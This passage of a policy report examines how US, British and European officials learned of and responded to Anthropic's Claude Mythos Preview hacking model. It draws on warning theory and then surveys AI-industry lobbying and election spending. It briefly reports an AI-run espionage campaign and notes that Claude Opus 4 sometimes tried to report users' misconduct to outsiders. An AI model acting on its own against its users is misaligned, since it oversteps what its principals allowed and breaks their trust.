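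A dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon made matters harder. Earlier in the year Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon declared the company a supply-chain risk, and Trump ordered the whole government to stop using its products. A court blocked that ban in late March. By mid-April civilian agencies could do business with Anthropic again, although the administration was still fighting the company in court.

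On 17 April Amodei met Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, and Bessent. Both sides described the talks in friendly terms, and the White House called them "productive and constructive", according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic, Trump Officials Meet to Discuss Mythos Access* (2026). Citing Axios, heise online's *Anthropic and US government in talks again about cooperation* reported that the participants discussed how Anthropic makes decisions and how to handle the release of new models. They announced no decision about agencies' access.

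Intelligence agencies reacted faster than civilian ones. On 19 April 2026, Axios reported that the NSA was using Mythos, even though it is part of the department that had blacklisted Anthropic. Two days later, Axios reported that CISA, the country's main civilian cyber defence agency, did not have the model, although more than 40 companies and other organisations did by then.

Anthropic had briefed CISA before the announcement, but the agency did not have access to the model. CISA's job is to find weak points in government networks and advise power companies and banks. With access, it could have searched for flaws itself and told others which repairs were most urgent. CISA had also lost more than a third of its workforce, and its acting director told Congress that its resources were "more limited than I would like". Axios could not establish whether the agency's turmoil had slowed its efforts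 to get the model.

State officials had to rely on public information. California's cybersecurity centre, Cal-CSIC, published *Anthropic Claude Mythos* (2026) on 28 April, three weeks after the announcement. The bulletin cites Anthropic's published documents, two security companies and Reuters, and misdates the announcement as 14 April instead of 7 April. Its advice was sensible but mostly standard: to use multi-factor authentication at once and to start repairing critical flaws faster within 30 to 90 days.

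Anthropic gave federal technology chiefs detailed briefings on defending networks against AI-powered attacks on 7 and 8 May, a month after the announcement, according to Washington Technology's *Anthropic held cyberthreat briefings with agency CIOs last month*. The company also briefed members of the House Homeland Security Committee in mid-May. Defense One's *Feds want Mythos—and clear usage guidance from the White House* (2026) reported that several senior technology officials were still frustrated in June by the lack of White House guidance on adopting the model. CISA was still not using Mythos about nine weeks after the announcement, although a White House official described access as "imminent" in Nextgov/FCW's *White House discussions are weighing giving CISA Mythos access*.

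The news therefore took at most 33 days to get from Anthropic's testers to top officials, and at least another 39 to reach agency technology chiefs in a detailed briefing. Much of the second delay was within the government's control. There were good reasons to be cautious about giving more people a powerful hacking tool, but they did not apply to a briefing on how to defend against one.

### The first formal measure

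Trump signed *Executive Order 14409* (Federal Register, 2026) on 2 June, 56 days after the announcement and at least 65 days after senior officials had learned of the ability. Washington Technology reported that he had postponed an earlier, stronger version because he feared it might hold back innovation. Part of the delay thus came from disagreement about what to do, and earlier notice might not have shortened that part.

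The order did not restrict Mythos, because the order's voluntary reviews were for later models. On the day it was signed, Anthropic added about 150 partners to Project Glasswing, including organisations in power, water and healthcare, sectors that the first group had not covered. The new partners received Mythos eight weeks after the first group, which included Apple and Google.

Officials had done useful work in the meantime without any formal measure. The bank meeting needed no new legal authority, and in the first few weeks persuading people to repair their software was probably more urgent than writing rules for later models. Response time, as defined here, is how long the government took to commit to a policy, so it leaves out that work. The delay still matters to companies that have to plan around a policy and to agencies waiting for instructions.

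### The four episodes compared

For each date, the table names the source in brackets.

| Episode | Developer found the capability | Officials learned of it | First formal US measure | Notice time | Response time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | No clear date | 30 November 2022 at the latest (OpenAI's launch announcement) | 30 October 2023 (Executive Order 14110) | Unknown | 334 days |
| Safeguards against biological misuse | No clear date | 22 May 2025 at the latest for Anthropic's model (its safeguards announcement); 17 July 2025 for OpenAI's (its system card) | None aimed at this ability | Unknown | No measure |
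| AI-run espionage campaign | Mid-September 2025, from a live attack (Anthropic's report of 13 November 2025) | Within about ten days (the same report) | None specific to the campaign | About ten days at most | No measure |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 24 to 28 February 2026 (Anthropic; OODA Loop) | 29 March 2026 at the latest (Axios) | 2 June 2026 (Federal Register) | 33 days at most | 65 days at least |

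If Anthropic warned officials in early March, the notice time for Mythos was shorter and the response time was longer by the same number of days. The total time from discovery to order was 94 to 98 days either way.

The result changes much more if the count starts earlier. Other models had already worried their developers in this way before Mythos. In early February, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it had rated High for hacking, and Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, which could find unknown flaws in working software. Stanislav Fort, founder of the security company AISLE, later showed that eight much smaller models could detect one of the flaws Anthropic had presented as a Mythos discovery, a 17-year-old bug in the FreeBSD operating system. Detecting a flaw is easier than finding and exploiting it without human help, as Anthropic said Mythos had done, but part of the ability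 existed earlier and in cheaper models. If the espionage campaign counts as the first public warning that AI could run attacks, the government took 201 days from Anthropic's report to sign an order on the subject.

Only two episodes produced a response time, so the fall from 334 days to 65 doesn't establish a trend. The episodes also happened under different presidents, and one concerned a popular chatbot while the other concerned a model that could break into operating systems. The table also doesn't measure whether either order made anyone safer.

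The choice of cases also makes the government's record look better than it is. All four became public because an American company released a product or reported a problem. A dangerous ability that a company found and kept secret, or that nobody found, would not appear in the table. We therefore can't use these four cases to estimate how often officials miss a capability altogether.

### A warning that the developer chose to give

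Some evidence suggests that the government reacted quickly. The White House organised a response across several agencies within days of learning about Mythos, according to The Hill's *Anthropic’s Mythos puts DC, Wall Street on high alert* (2026). The vice president questioned company heads before the public announcement, and the Treasury warned banks on the day of the announcement. This was fast for a technology whose significance was still in dispute. The security expert Bruce Schneier called the launch "very much a PR play", though he thought people were right to panic about the implications.

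Dean Ball, a co-author of the AI Action Plan, was less impressed. "The administration was not prepared to deal with this," he told The Hill. Some officials had predicted the previous summer that AI progress would level off, and were now realising that it had not. Both judgements can be right, because senior officials moved quickly once told but had few plans ready.

The bigger weakness in the favourable reading is that officials learned about Mythos because it suited Anthropic to tell them. Clark explained the company's position as "the government has to know about this stuff" and promised to discuss later models too. But Anthropic also had something to gain, because it was suing the government over the Pentagon's blacklisting and needed friends in other departments. In Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026), one administration official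 accused the company of "fear tactics" and of using Mythos "to find friendly ears in the government", and thought the approach was working.

A company in a different position might stay silent for fear that officials would delay its product or that a rival would reach the market first. If the company had stayed silent about Mythos, the leak would still have alerted officials on 26 March, 30 days after internal use began. But the leak was an accident, and it contained the company's claims without the test results behind them. Government testers might also have found the ability if the company had given them the model.

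Anthropic also gave the government time by holding Mythos back. Amodei said in October that the company had done so for four months, according to *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026). That is about twice the 56 days between the announcement and the order. If Anthropic had put the model on general sale on 7 April, hackers would have had access to it throughout the official response.

US officials would find it even harder to recognise a jump in capability in a foreign model. A Chinese developer has no reason to brief the US Treasury before a launch, so they would have to rely on their intelligence agencies or wait to test the model after its release. They would also lose the kind of warning that exposed the espionage campaign. Anthropic caught the attackers because their requests passed through its systems. With an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download, the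 attackers could have run the model on their own machines, with no developer watching.

### Britain and the rest of Europe

British officials, like American ones, learned about Claude Mythos Preview from Anthropic. The company briefed both governments around the time of the announcement, according to Digital Watch's *Claude Mythos Preview sets new benchmark for AI capability*. The article did not date the first British briefing, so it is uncertain when British officials first knew about the model. OECD's *Anthropic's Mythos AI Raises Cybersecurity and Governance Concerns in US and UK* (2026) stated on 18 April that both British and American intelligence agencies had used the model, but this is weak evidence because an AI system wrote the summary from press coverage.

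Britain had an advantage because UK AISI ran its own tests and published the results. A British hospital or local council could read a government assessment of what Mythos could do and what the tests had left unanswered, while many American agencies depended on a briefing by the model's developer. But UK AISI's access was still voluntary, so Britain was no better protected against a company that did not disclose what its model could do.

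Authorities elsewhere in Europe could have read about Mythos from the day of the leak. By mid-April, financiers from around the world were discussing the model at the spring meetings of the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank in Washington, worried that it could get past banks' defences. The EU's notification rule would have added little, because a notice about training compute would not have revealed that the model could break into operating systems.

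One European regulator took formal action sooner. On 30 March 2023, 120 days after ChatGPT's launch and seven months before Biden's order, Italy's data protection regulator ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data. It was concerned with privacy, so the order is not evidence that Italy recognised a security risk sooner. The regulator could move quickly because it already had the legal power to act.

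## Why do warnings fail to produce preparation?

Senior US officials received a private warning about Claude Mythos Preview at least nine days before Anthropic announced it, after months of more general warnings about AI and hacking. They still had few plans ready when the announcement came. Scholars described the same pattern in wars and older technologies long before AI companies existed, and four of their theories apply here.

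### Four theories of warning

In *Pearl Harbor: Warning and Decision* (1962), the historian Roberta Wohlstetter asked why Japan's attack in December 1941 surprised the US government even though it was reading Japan's coded diplomatic messages. She argued that the relevant messages (signals) were hidden among many more that were irrelevant or misleading (noise). In September 1941, for example, Tokyo asked its consulate in Honolulu to divide Pearl Harbor into areas and report which warships lay in each. Japan was also gathering information on other American ports, so the request stood out less then than it does in hindsight, and the commanders in Hawaii never saw it. Wohlstetter concluded that governments could not count on a clear warning, so their defences had to work with ambiguous ones.

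Her theory predicts that officials will have plenty of evidence about AI but will struggle to pick out what matters. This fits the months before Mythos fairly well. Anthropic's report on the AI-run espionage campaign and OpenAI's first model rated High for hacking both appeared among many product launches and record test scores.

The political scientist Richard Betts put more of the blame on leaders. He argued in "Analysis, War, and Decision" (1978) and *Surprise Attack* (1982) that governments usually receive some warning, and that the worst mistakes come when leaders decide how to respond. Acting is expensive, the evidence is uncertain, and each false alarm makes the next warning harder to believe. In the spring of 1973, Israel put its forces on a costly alert because Egypt seemed to be preparing an attack, but none came. That October, Israeli leaders saw similar signs and hesitated until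 hours before Egypt and Syria attacked. If Betts is right, better tests of AI models will not be enough to make governments prepare. The Mythos dates support his view, because officials took about twice as long to respond as the news took to reach them.

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge argued that a government can easily change a technology's course while it is new, but doesn't yet know what harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, so many people depend on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. One of his examples was an early British inquiry into the motor car, whose members thought the most serious problem was dust from untarred roads. He advised governments to prefer choices that they could reverse. If he is right, AI controls will be easiest to impose when nobody can prove that they are necessary. Open-weight models are an extreme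 case, because a developer can't take one back after release.

John Kingdon's *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) explains why policy sometimes changes suddenly. Officials must recognise a problem, have a workable proposal and face favourable politics at the same time. Kingdon called the brief periods when this happens policy windows. Because they close quickly, governments tend to adopt an existing proposal. If Kingdon is right, an AI scare will lead to whatever plan is available, whether or not it suits the danger. The order of June 2026 fits that prediction, because it set up another voluntary review when CAISI already had voluntary testing agreements with the main developers.

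### Leicht's case against wake-up calls

Campaigners with a proposal that politicians reject today can always hope for a policy window tomorrow. Anton Leicht, in *Against Wake-Up Calls*, an essay of March 2025, warned AI policy groups of all kinds against relying on that hope. He gave four main reasons:

- Safeguards may prevent the small harms that would have served as a warning. The first group to get past them would then be determined and well funded, and might do enormous damage.
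- Near misses attract little attention. If a supplier becomes suspicious and refuses an AI agent's order for a pathogen, the story makes a good slide in a presentation but doesn't reach the front page.
- Investigators may discover AI's part in an attack too late. A cyberattack by amateurs using AI could look like the work of skilled hackers, so politicians would respond with better firewalls and leave AI alone.
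- The first shock may concern the wrong problem. A faked video that causes a stock market panic could dominate the debate, although it would have little to do with the most serious risks.

Leicht thought the effects of the last danger would persist, because politicians form their opinions during the first shock and later shocks change them less. He compared this to the Maginot Line, the fortifications France built along its German border in the 1930s, when it responded to the warning of an attack but prepared for the wrong kind.

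The events of 2026 contradict part of his argument. Mythos was a near miss in his sense, since Anthropic held the model back before anyone was known to have attacked with it, yet the news brought the heads of large banks to the Treasury and led to a presidential order. This near miss may have attracted so much attention because Anthropic had announced the danger itself and the possible victims included Wall Street. The biological safeguards of 2025 fit his argument better, because no formal measure followed them.

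The evidence on late discovery is mixed. Anthropic identified AI's part in the espionage campaign quickly, but it could not have done so if the attackers had run an open-weight model on their own computers.

Leicht's fear that the government would focus on the wrong problem has held up best so far. The June order covers hacking but leaves out biology, so the government may have built its new defences around the danger it saw first. The head of a think tank makes a similar complaint about the attention that followed Fable 5, a later Anthropic model. In *The current bottleneck is political will*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, they argue that policymakers "are still worried about the wrong risks", though they acknowledge a possible conflict of interest.

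### Forecasts of a government awakening

Other writers expected governments to recognise the importance of AI and take charge of it. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that the mood in Washington would turn sombre around 2026 or 2027. He expected the US government to have its own project by 2027 or 2028 to build AI as capable as people at most intellectual work. He thought no government would leave a technology of such military importance to start-ups, and compared the change of mood to the first weeks of Covid.

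*AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 by Daniel Kokotajlo and four colleagues, describes a more hesitant government. In early 2027 a fictional company shows its new model to officials, who are most interested in its hacking ability. After China steals the model, the government tightens security at the company. Officials don't join a committee overseeing the company until October 2027, after a whistleblower leaks evidence that a later model can't be trusted.

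Both forecasts were right that Washington would take AI much more seriously at about this time, and *AI 2027* correctly predicted that hacking would be the ability that caught officials' attention. But the government has not taken charge. In September 2026 Trump asked the leading companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary pact, and his administration has not explained how it will check that they comply, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by ABC News. Aschenbrenner's date for a government project has not yet passed, so he may still be right.

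Instead, the administration changed course abruptly several times. Less than two weeks after June's voluntary order, it cut off access to Mythos worldwide and blocked the public release of OpenAI's latest model. It lifted both restrictions at the end of the month. Leicht and Phillips-Robins (2026) concluded in *The Next Mythos Moments* that the administration was struggling to form a policy. By then Leicht was also calling Mythos a "warning shot" that officials should use to prepare, so he no longer thought such events always went unnoticed.

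### Staff and money

CAISI receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets, according to ABC News. *Prepared, Not Paralyzed*, a November 2025 report by Egan, Michaels and Withers from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, puts British funding for fiscal 2026 at $88 million. The EU's AI Office started with $54.2 million and employed more than 100 experts. The report recommends $59.2 million a year for CAISI.

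The spending gap between CAISI and the companies it tests is far wider. Egan and colleagues expected Meta, Amazon, Google and Microsoft to spend up to $320 billion on AI in 2025. At that rate, the four companies would spend an amount equal to CAISI's annual budget in about 16 minutes.

CAISI has also lacked stable leadership. The government hired a director in April 2026 and fired him within days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, as Bennet (2026) reported in *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*. Arvind Raman, who runs NIST, took over as acting head and was still doing both jobs in November. By August CAISI had stopped publishing its reports on AI models, and members of Congress were asking why. The wider science budget is unlikely to help, because federal research funding will fall in 2027, according to Kovac (2026) in *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost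 AI in government-backed scientific research*.

This shortage of money is only a partial explanation, because it didn't prevent officials from noticing the danger. CAISI completed more than 40 evaluations despite its small budget, and Anthropic briefed CAISI's staff on Mythos before the announcement. The shortage probably did more to stop officials from planning, since staff who are busy testing the latest model have little time to plan for the next one. Leicht and Phillips-Robins judged in July that neither the government nor private evaluators could test models on a large scale before release.

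### China, investment and opposition to regulation

Officials who want to restrict American AI companies face the objection that China would benefit. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* reported in June that GLM-5.2, a new Chinese open-source model, could match Anthropic's Opus 4.8 at carrying out tasks autonomously. David Sacks, the White House's former senior AI adviser, put the American lead at six to nine months. Others thought China would struggle to compete because it lacked the most advanced chips.

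Competition with China was probably one reason Trump weakened the June order, but he still restricted two leading American companies later that month. Alex Stamos, Facebook's former security chief, told Axios that Chinese military hackers were probably laughing at Americans for "cutting each other off left and right".

China's progress is also a reason to prepare. Egan and colleagues observe that cheaper and foreign models gain an ability soon after the best models do. If Sacks is right, when a new American model gains a dangerous ability, the government has six to nine months to prepare before a Chinese model has it too.

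The economy's reliance on AI investment gives officials another reason for caution. US private investment in AI reached $109.1 billion in 2024, almost 12 times China's total, according to Egan and colleagues. The evidence that this delayed the response to Mythos is indirect, and the administration probably would not have cut off Anthropic's most advanced model in June if fear of harming investment had been the deciding factor. Investors may have had more influence on how quickly the restrictions ended. People close to the technology industry had already objected to tougher rules before the June order.

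Some of those objections were matters of principle, and Leicht and Phillips-Robins accept that restraint can be the best response to new technology. Vance warned in Paris in February 2025 that too much regulation would mean "paralyzing one of the most promising technologies" in generations. Sacks and the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen dismissed most talk of AI danger as speculation by "doomers", according to Leicht and Phillips-Robins. But Sacks conceded that the hacking risks from Mythos were "more on the real side", and Vance grew more worried after a briefing. Both men's opposition weakened once they saw a specific danger, which suggests that opposition on principle mostly delays preparation until the danger has arrived.

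### Rivalry between agencies

Preparation also depends on agencies sharing information and agreeing on who is in charge. Egan and colleagues recommended in 2025 that CAISI lead the government's work on AI risks. The June order instead gave the main decision to the NSA.

CAISI's place in the government then became unclear. Around April, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had invited two White House officials, science adviser Michael Kratsios and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, to help manage it. In October the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) cited a White House official, quoted by The Information, who blamed poor coordination with the Commerce Department. That month Trump also gave the director of national intelligence,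 Jay Clayton, the job of coordinating AI policy across the government.

Some people hope that working closer to the president will bring CAISI more influence and money, but critics told the Associated Press that the White House might tone down findings to please the industry. A more immediate danger is that a CAISI tester who finds something alarming now has several possible superiors to tell. Wohlstetter explained Pearl Harbor partly by a similar problem, since different offices held different pieces of the evidence.

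Rivalry affected the Mythos response. The NSA was using the model in April, while CISA still had no access two months later. Axios reported in June that infighting in Washington was slowing preparations, even as the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned that a sharp rise in AI-driven cyber threats was only months away.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

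The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic caused further confusion. US defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon signed an agreement worth up to $200 million with the company. Anthropic's terms allowed military users to use Claude for offensive cyber operations, but not for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told the company to accept "all lawful uses", according to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California.

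Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, met Amodei on 24 February 2026. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" but objected to a supplier having a veto over the military. Amodei argued that today's AI was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and that existing law was not written with AI's surveillance capabilities in mind. Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would declare it a supply-chain risk, or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide its models without restrictions. Anthropic refused on 26 February, and the next day Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products.

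By coincidence, Anthropic's staff began using Mythos internally on the day of that meeting. The government broke with Anthropic in the same week that the company was discovering what Mythos could do. Hegseth's threat to compel Anthropic concerned the terms of a contract, although it looks like the takeover that Aschenbrenner predicted. According to the district court, Hegseth did not claim at the meeting that the models were unsafe.

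Anthropic sued on 9 March in two courts, because the Pentagon had relied on two different laws. The courts reached opposite conclusions:

- The district court in California ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on 27 August. It found that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its speech. The government had justified its actions in a single four-page memo, and conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model.
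- The federal appeals court in Washington upheld the Pentagon's decision to exclude Claude from its own supply chain, by two votes to one, on 25 September. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the majority's view that the Pentagon had "ample support" for finding a national-security risk.

On 8 April, the day after Anthropic announced Mythos, the appeals court refused to suspend the Pentagon's decision. Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records that the judges were reluctant to manage how the Pentagon obtained "vital AI technology during an active military conflict". On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which was still open in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree, because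 it has reversed three major pro-government rulings since 2018.

The warning about Mythos reached senior officials despite the dispute. The dispute caused harm later, when agencies had to decide whether they could use the model. Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* reported that the White House at one point considered ordering the removal of all Anthropic products from the government, yet agencies tested Mythos anyway. Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law expert at George Washington University, explained that one agency's contract terms can become the policy of the whole administration. Other agencies then look for exceptions.

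The government never settled on one position. In early June the Pentagon reaffirmed that Anthropic was a supply-chain risk (Miller, 2026, *US DoD reaffirmed Anthropic's supply chain risk designation, appeals court told*). That same week, Trump signed the order inviting developers to submit their models for government review. In August the district court noted that officials were still discussing sensitive work with Anthropic on Mythos, and thought this was hard to reconcile with a real fear of sabotage.

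### Congress

Congress could settle some of these arguments by giving one agency a clear role, more money and legal powers. It has moved slowly, though its members agree on more than its record suggests. In June 2026 the House science committee voted unanimously for a bill to establish CAISI in law. The bill would authorise $20 million a year, whereas Congress had provided at most $10 million for 2026, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

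The bill's sponsor, Republican Jay Obernolte, called his own figure "insufficient" and proposed $100 million a year. He then withdrew the amendment, saying that nobody could yet know how much CAISI needed. He also withdrew a proposal to remove a limit on how many technical experts CAISI could hire. The committee's chairman also favoured more money, but didn't want a dispute over the figure to endanger the bill.

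CAISI needs staff to work out what threats the government faces, but Congress wanted a clearer idea of the work before deciding how many staff to fund. This is a small example of how uncertainty delays preparation even when nobody opposes it. Obernolte was working with the Democrat Lori Trahan on a wider AI bill that would override many state laws. Leicht and Phillips-Robins thought in July that Congress was unlikely to pass a major AI law in 2026. They urged the administration not to wait for one, partly because agencies would need months to prepare to carry it out.

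### Weeks for software, years for vaccines

How much a delay matters depends on how long the defence takes to build. Leicht and Phillips-Robins call Mythos "in some ways, easy to deal with" because a few weeks' head start might have been enough for software makers such as Mozilla and Palo Alto Networks to repair the flaws Mythos found.

Even after a software company releases a repair for a flaw, computers remain vulnerable until someone installs it. Microsoft released a repair for the flaw behind the WannaCry attack in March 2017, but two months later the attack disrupted British hospitals that had not updated their computers. A government that acts late can still speed up the repairs.

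Biological defences take much longer. Covid vaccines were the fastest ever developed, but the first emergency approvals still came in December 2020, about 11 months after the virus's genetic sequence was published. Scientists had years of earlier research to build on, and factories then needed many more months to supply the world. Restocking protective equipment can be just as slow. The United States used up much of its stock of medical masks in the 2009 flu pandemic and had not replaced most of them when Covid arrived.

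The time available for a defence is the warning time minus the time officials spend deciding. Suppose an American company finds that its new model can help a novice to make a dangerous virus, and that an uncontrolled foreign model will have the same ability nine months later. If officials took 65 days to respond, as they did with Mythos, they would have about seven months left. That is long enough to repair a great deal of software, but not to develop a vaccine, which would take 11 months even at the Covid pace. Even an immediate decision would leave only nine months, so the government would have to start before the warning came.

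Leicht and Phillips-Robins therefore recommend that governments set up screening of synthetic DNA orders, monitor for new pathogens and stockpile protective equipment. These measures would also help in a natural outbreak, so the money would not be wasted if the AI danger never appeared.

Some choices are also hard to reverse, as Collingridge warned. Once a developer has released an open-weight model, or a company has shipped advanced chips abroad, officials may be unable to undo the decision, so they have to consider the risks before they can see them clearly.

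### How lack of preparation leads to overreaction

A government without plans may do nothing or do too much. If officials have no tested safeguards to choose from, they can only ignore a frightening discovery or ban the product. The administration came close to both within weeks in 2026. Kevin Hassett, the president's economic adviser, suggested that companies should have to prove their models safe before release, as drug makers do. Soon after, the administration cut off Mythos altogether because of a weakness that Anthropic said was common in other public models.

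That decision may have hurt the people it was meant to protect. *EU’s AI Sovereignty Between Mythos and GLM 5.2*, from ICLE, a research centre generally sceptical of regulation, argues that the shutdown disrupted the Project Glasswing partners' efforts to repair software.

Overreaction can also prevent future warnings. Leicht and Phillips-Robins worry that a company that discovers a biological danger in its next model might keep quiet if it expects an arbitrary ban. Companies already had reasons to say less. Egan and colleagues report that lawyers advised one developer not to work with the government on tests for chemical, biological and nuclear dangers, because the results might expose it to lawsuits or regulation. They also note that a company that is honest about its models' problems can look worse than its rivals. Anthropic was criticised after disclosing that Claude Opus 4 sometimes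 tried to report users' misconduct to outsiders, although later tests found similar behaviour in other companies' models.

Egan and colleagues fear that one serious accident could set AI back for decades, and point to nuclear power. The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania killed nobody, but after it and the much worse Chernobyl disaster in 1986, the United States approved no new reactors for more than 30 years. The comparison is imperfect, because utilities were ordering fewer reactors even before 1979 as costs rose. But it supports Egan and colleagues' argument that officials who have practised their response are less likely to panic.

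### The case for waiting

Governments have good reasons not to act on every warning, since many turn out to be wrong or premature. In February 2019 OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2, an early text generator, because it feared misuse. It released the model that November after finding no strong evidence of harm. In March 2023 more than 1,000 technology leaders and researchers, including Elon Musk, signed a letter calling for a pause of at least six months in training models more powerful than GPT-4. Egan and colleagues argue that the United States would have missed important breakthroughs if it had paused. A short pause might only have delayed those breakthroughs, but the delay would still have been a loss, and its benefits are hard to identify.

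Waiting also brings better information. If officials had regulated AI in 2023, they might have focused on chatbots and missed the hacking agents of 2026, much as the British inquiry focused on dust. And as Betts pointed out, a government that reacts to every alarm will have trouble persuading people when the danger is real.

These arguments are strongest against expensive measures. Suppose one warning in 20 is correct, and each correct warning is followed by an attack that would cost $10 billion without preparation. Preparation that halves the damage then has a one-in-20 chance of saving $5 billion, so it is worth $250 million on average. On these invented figures, a $60 million testing centre would be worth building even though most warnings were false, but a ban that cost the economy $1 billion would not be justified.

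The case for waiting also assumes that officials will still have time to act once the evidence improves. That is often true for software but not for vaccines, and Egan and colleagues call a wait-and-see approach "woefully inadequate" for risks whose remedies are slow to develop. A government can reasonably wait for strong evidence before it restricts a model, but it needs to fund testers, and biological defences that take a long time to develop, while the evidence is still weak.

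## How does the AI industry try to influence the rules?

AI companies pay lobbyists, fund election campaigns and call political leaders. They also hire former officials, answer government consultations, pay for research and decide which technical facts officials see. Only lobbying and campaign spending leave a detailed public record, which shows what companies paid but not what they gained. The companies disagree with each other, and in the November 2026 midterm elections they and their investors funded both sides of the argument over regulation.

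### Lobbyists and private calls

Companies that employ lobbyists in Washington must report every quarter how much they spent on lobbying, which subjects they raised and which parts of the government they contacted. A lobbyist typically explains to an official how a proposal would affect the client, offers facts and suggests different wording. Overworked congressional aides may welcome this help.

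The table shows how much six companies spent on federal lobbying, in millions of dollars. Most of the 2025 figures come from *Armies of Lobbyists Helped Big Tech Rack up Victories*, an analysis by the political reform group Issue One. Anthropic's 2025 figure comes from Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026). The 2026 column gives the total for the first two quarters. The first-quarter figures come from Tech Oversight, a campaign group, which took them from Issue One. The second-quarter figures come from Issue One's *Big Tech Spends Millions to Buy Influence in Washington*.

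| Company | 2025 | January to June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | 26.3 | 13.1 |
| Alphabet (Google) | 16.6 | 9.4 |
| Microsoft | 10.1 | 5.6 |
| Nvidia | 5.0 | 2.6 |
| Anthropic | 3.1 | 3.6 |
| OpenAI | 3.0 | 2.2 |

Counts of lobbying spending differ, and *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying*, for example, puts Alphabet's 2025 total at $13.1 million. Meta's total was the highest of any company in any industry, but much of it had little to do with dangerous AI, since Meta also lobbies on children's safety and privacy. Anthropic and OpenAI spend much less, but their spending is rising fast. Together with Nvidia, they spent 61% more in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, according to *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*, an investigation by the government watchdog POGO.

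Groups outside the AI industry also lobby on AI. Lobbyists earned almost $130 million from AI-related work in 2025, and music industry groups were among the heavy spenders, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead*.

The filings give the subject of a conversation but not what the company asked for, so they show that Meta lobbied on chip exports but not whether it wanted more of them. The law also counts people as lobbyists only if they spend at least a fifth of their time for a client on lobbying, so a chief executive who rings the president does not normally have to register. Such calls can matter more than months of paid lobbying. For example, Trump put off signing an AI order in May 2026 after industry figures called him.

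Donations may make it easier to get such a call answered. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026), a critical study by a group that wants tighter campaign finance laws, traces the industry's political spending to donations for Trump's inauguration. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife later gave $25 million to MAGA Inc., the main group supporting Trump. But a president who sees AI as vital to the economy would probably talk to the heads of the leading companies anyway.

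### People, comments and research

Some people move between industry and government. David Sacks, a venture capitalist, became Trump's senior adviser on AI. He sold some large holdings, but he and his firm kept more than 400 investments in AI-related companies, according to Issue One. Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of what is now CAISI, left the government in 2025 and joined Anthropic, whose models CAISI tests.

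People move between jobs in government and jobs at AI companies. Governments that can't match the companies' salaries may have no other way to get people who understand the technology, and companies gain staff who know how officials think and whom to call. The danger is that officials go easy on a future employer or see every problem as their former colleagues do. A job change alone does not show that either has happened.

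Companies also answer public consultations. The White House received more than 10,000 responses before it wrote its AI Action Plan in 2025. When a US agency proposes a binding rule, it generally has to respond to significant comments, or a court may strike the rule down. This favours anyone who can afford to write long technical comments. The legal scholar Wendy Wagner argued in 2010 that companies can send an agency so much detail that other groups cannot keep up, which she called "information capture".

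Industry money also reaches the research that policymakers read. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) found that a 2024 article calling for evidence-based AI policy had 17 authors, five of whom had undisclosed ties to companies. One was Meta's vice president of AI research. The 2025 paper compares demands for more evidence to the tactics tobacco and fossil fuel companies used to delay regulation. The ties should have been disclosed, but they do not make the article wrong, and people with no financial interest also want evidence before they accept costly rules.

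The last channel matters most for whether governments notice new dangers. A developer can influence officials without saying anything false, by choosing when to brief them and which version of a model to give them. It may also limit what an outside assessor can publish, as Anthropic did with METR. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) describes the resulting problem, in which lawmakers who know they lack expertise turn to the dominant companies, which "are not disinterested".

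### Campaign money

Most of the industry's election money goes through super PACs, committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on US elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. The largest network, Leading the Future, launched in August 2025 with about $100 million. It supports light regulation and a single national law that overrides state laws. The venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). The Brockmans are also among its biggest donors.

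The Public First network, on the other side, wants stronger safeguards. Anthropic gave $20 million to the network's nonprofit arm, Public First Action, in February 2026. The company said it did not want to "sit on the sidelines" while others made AI policy, according to Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026). It gave another $20 million in late July, according to *Anthropic splashes out $40M in fight over AI regulations in Congress* (Earle, 2026). The two gifts totalled about 11 times what Anthropic spent on lobbying in the first half of the year.

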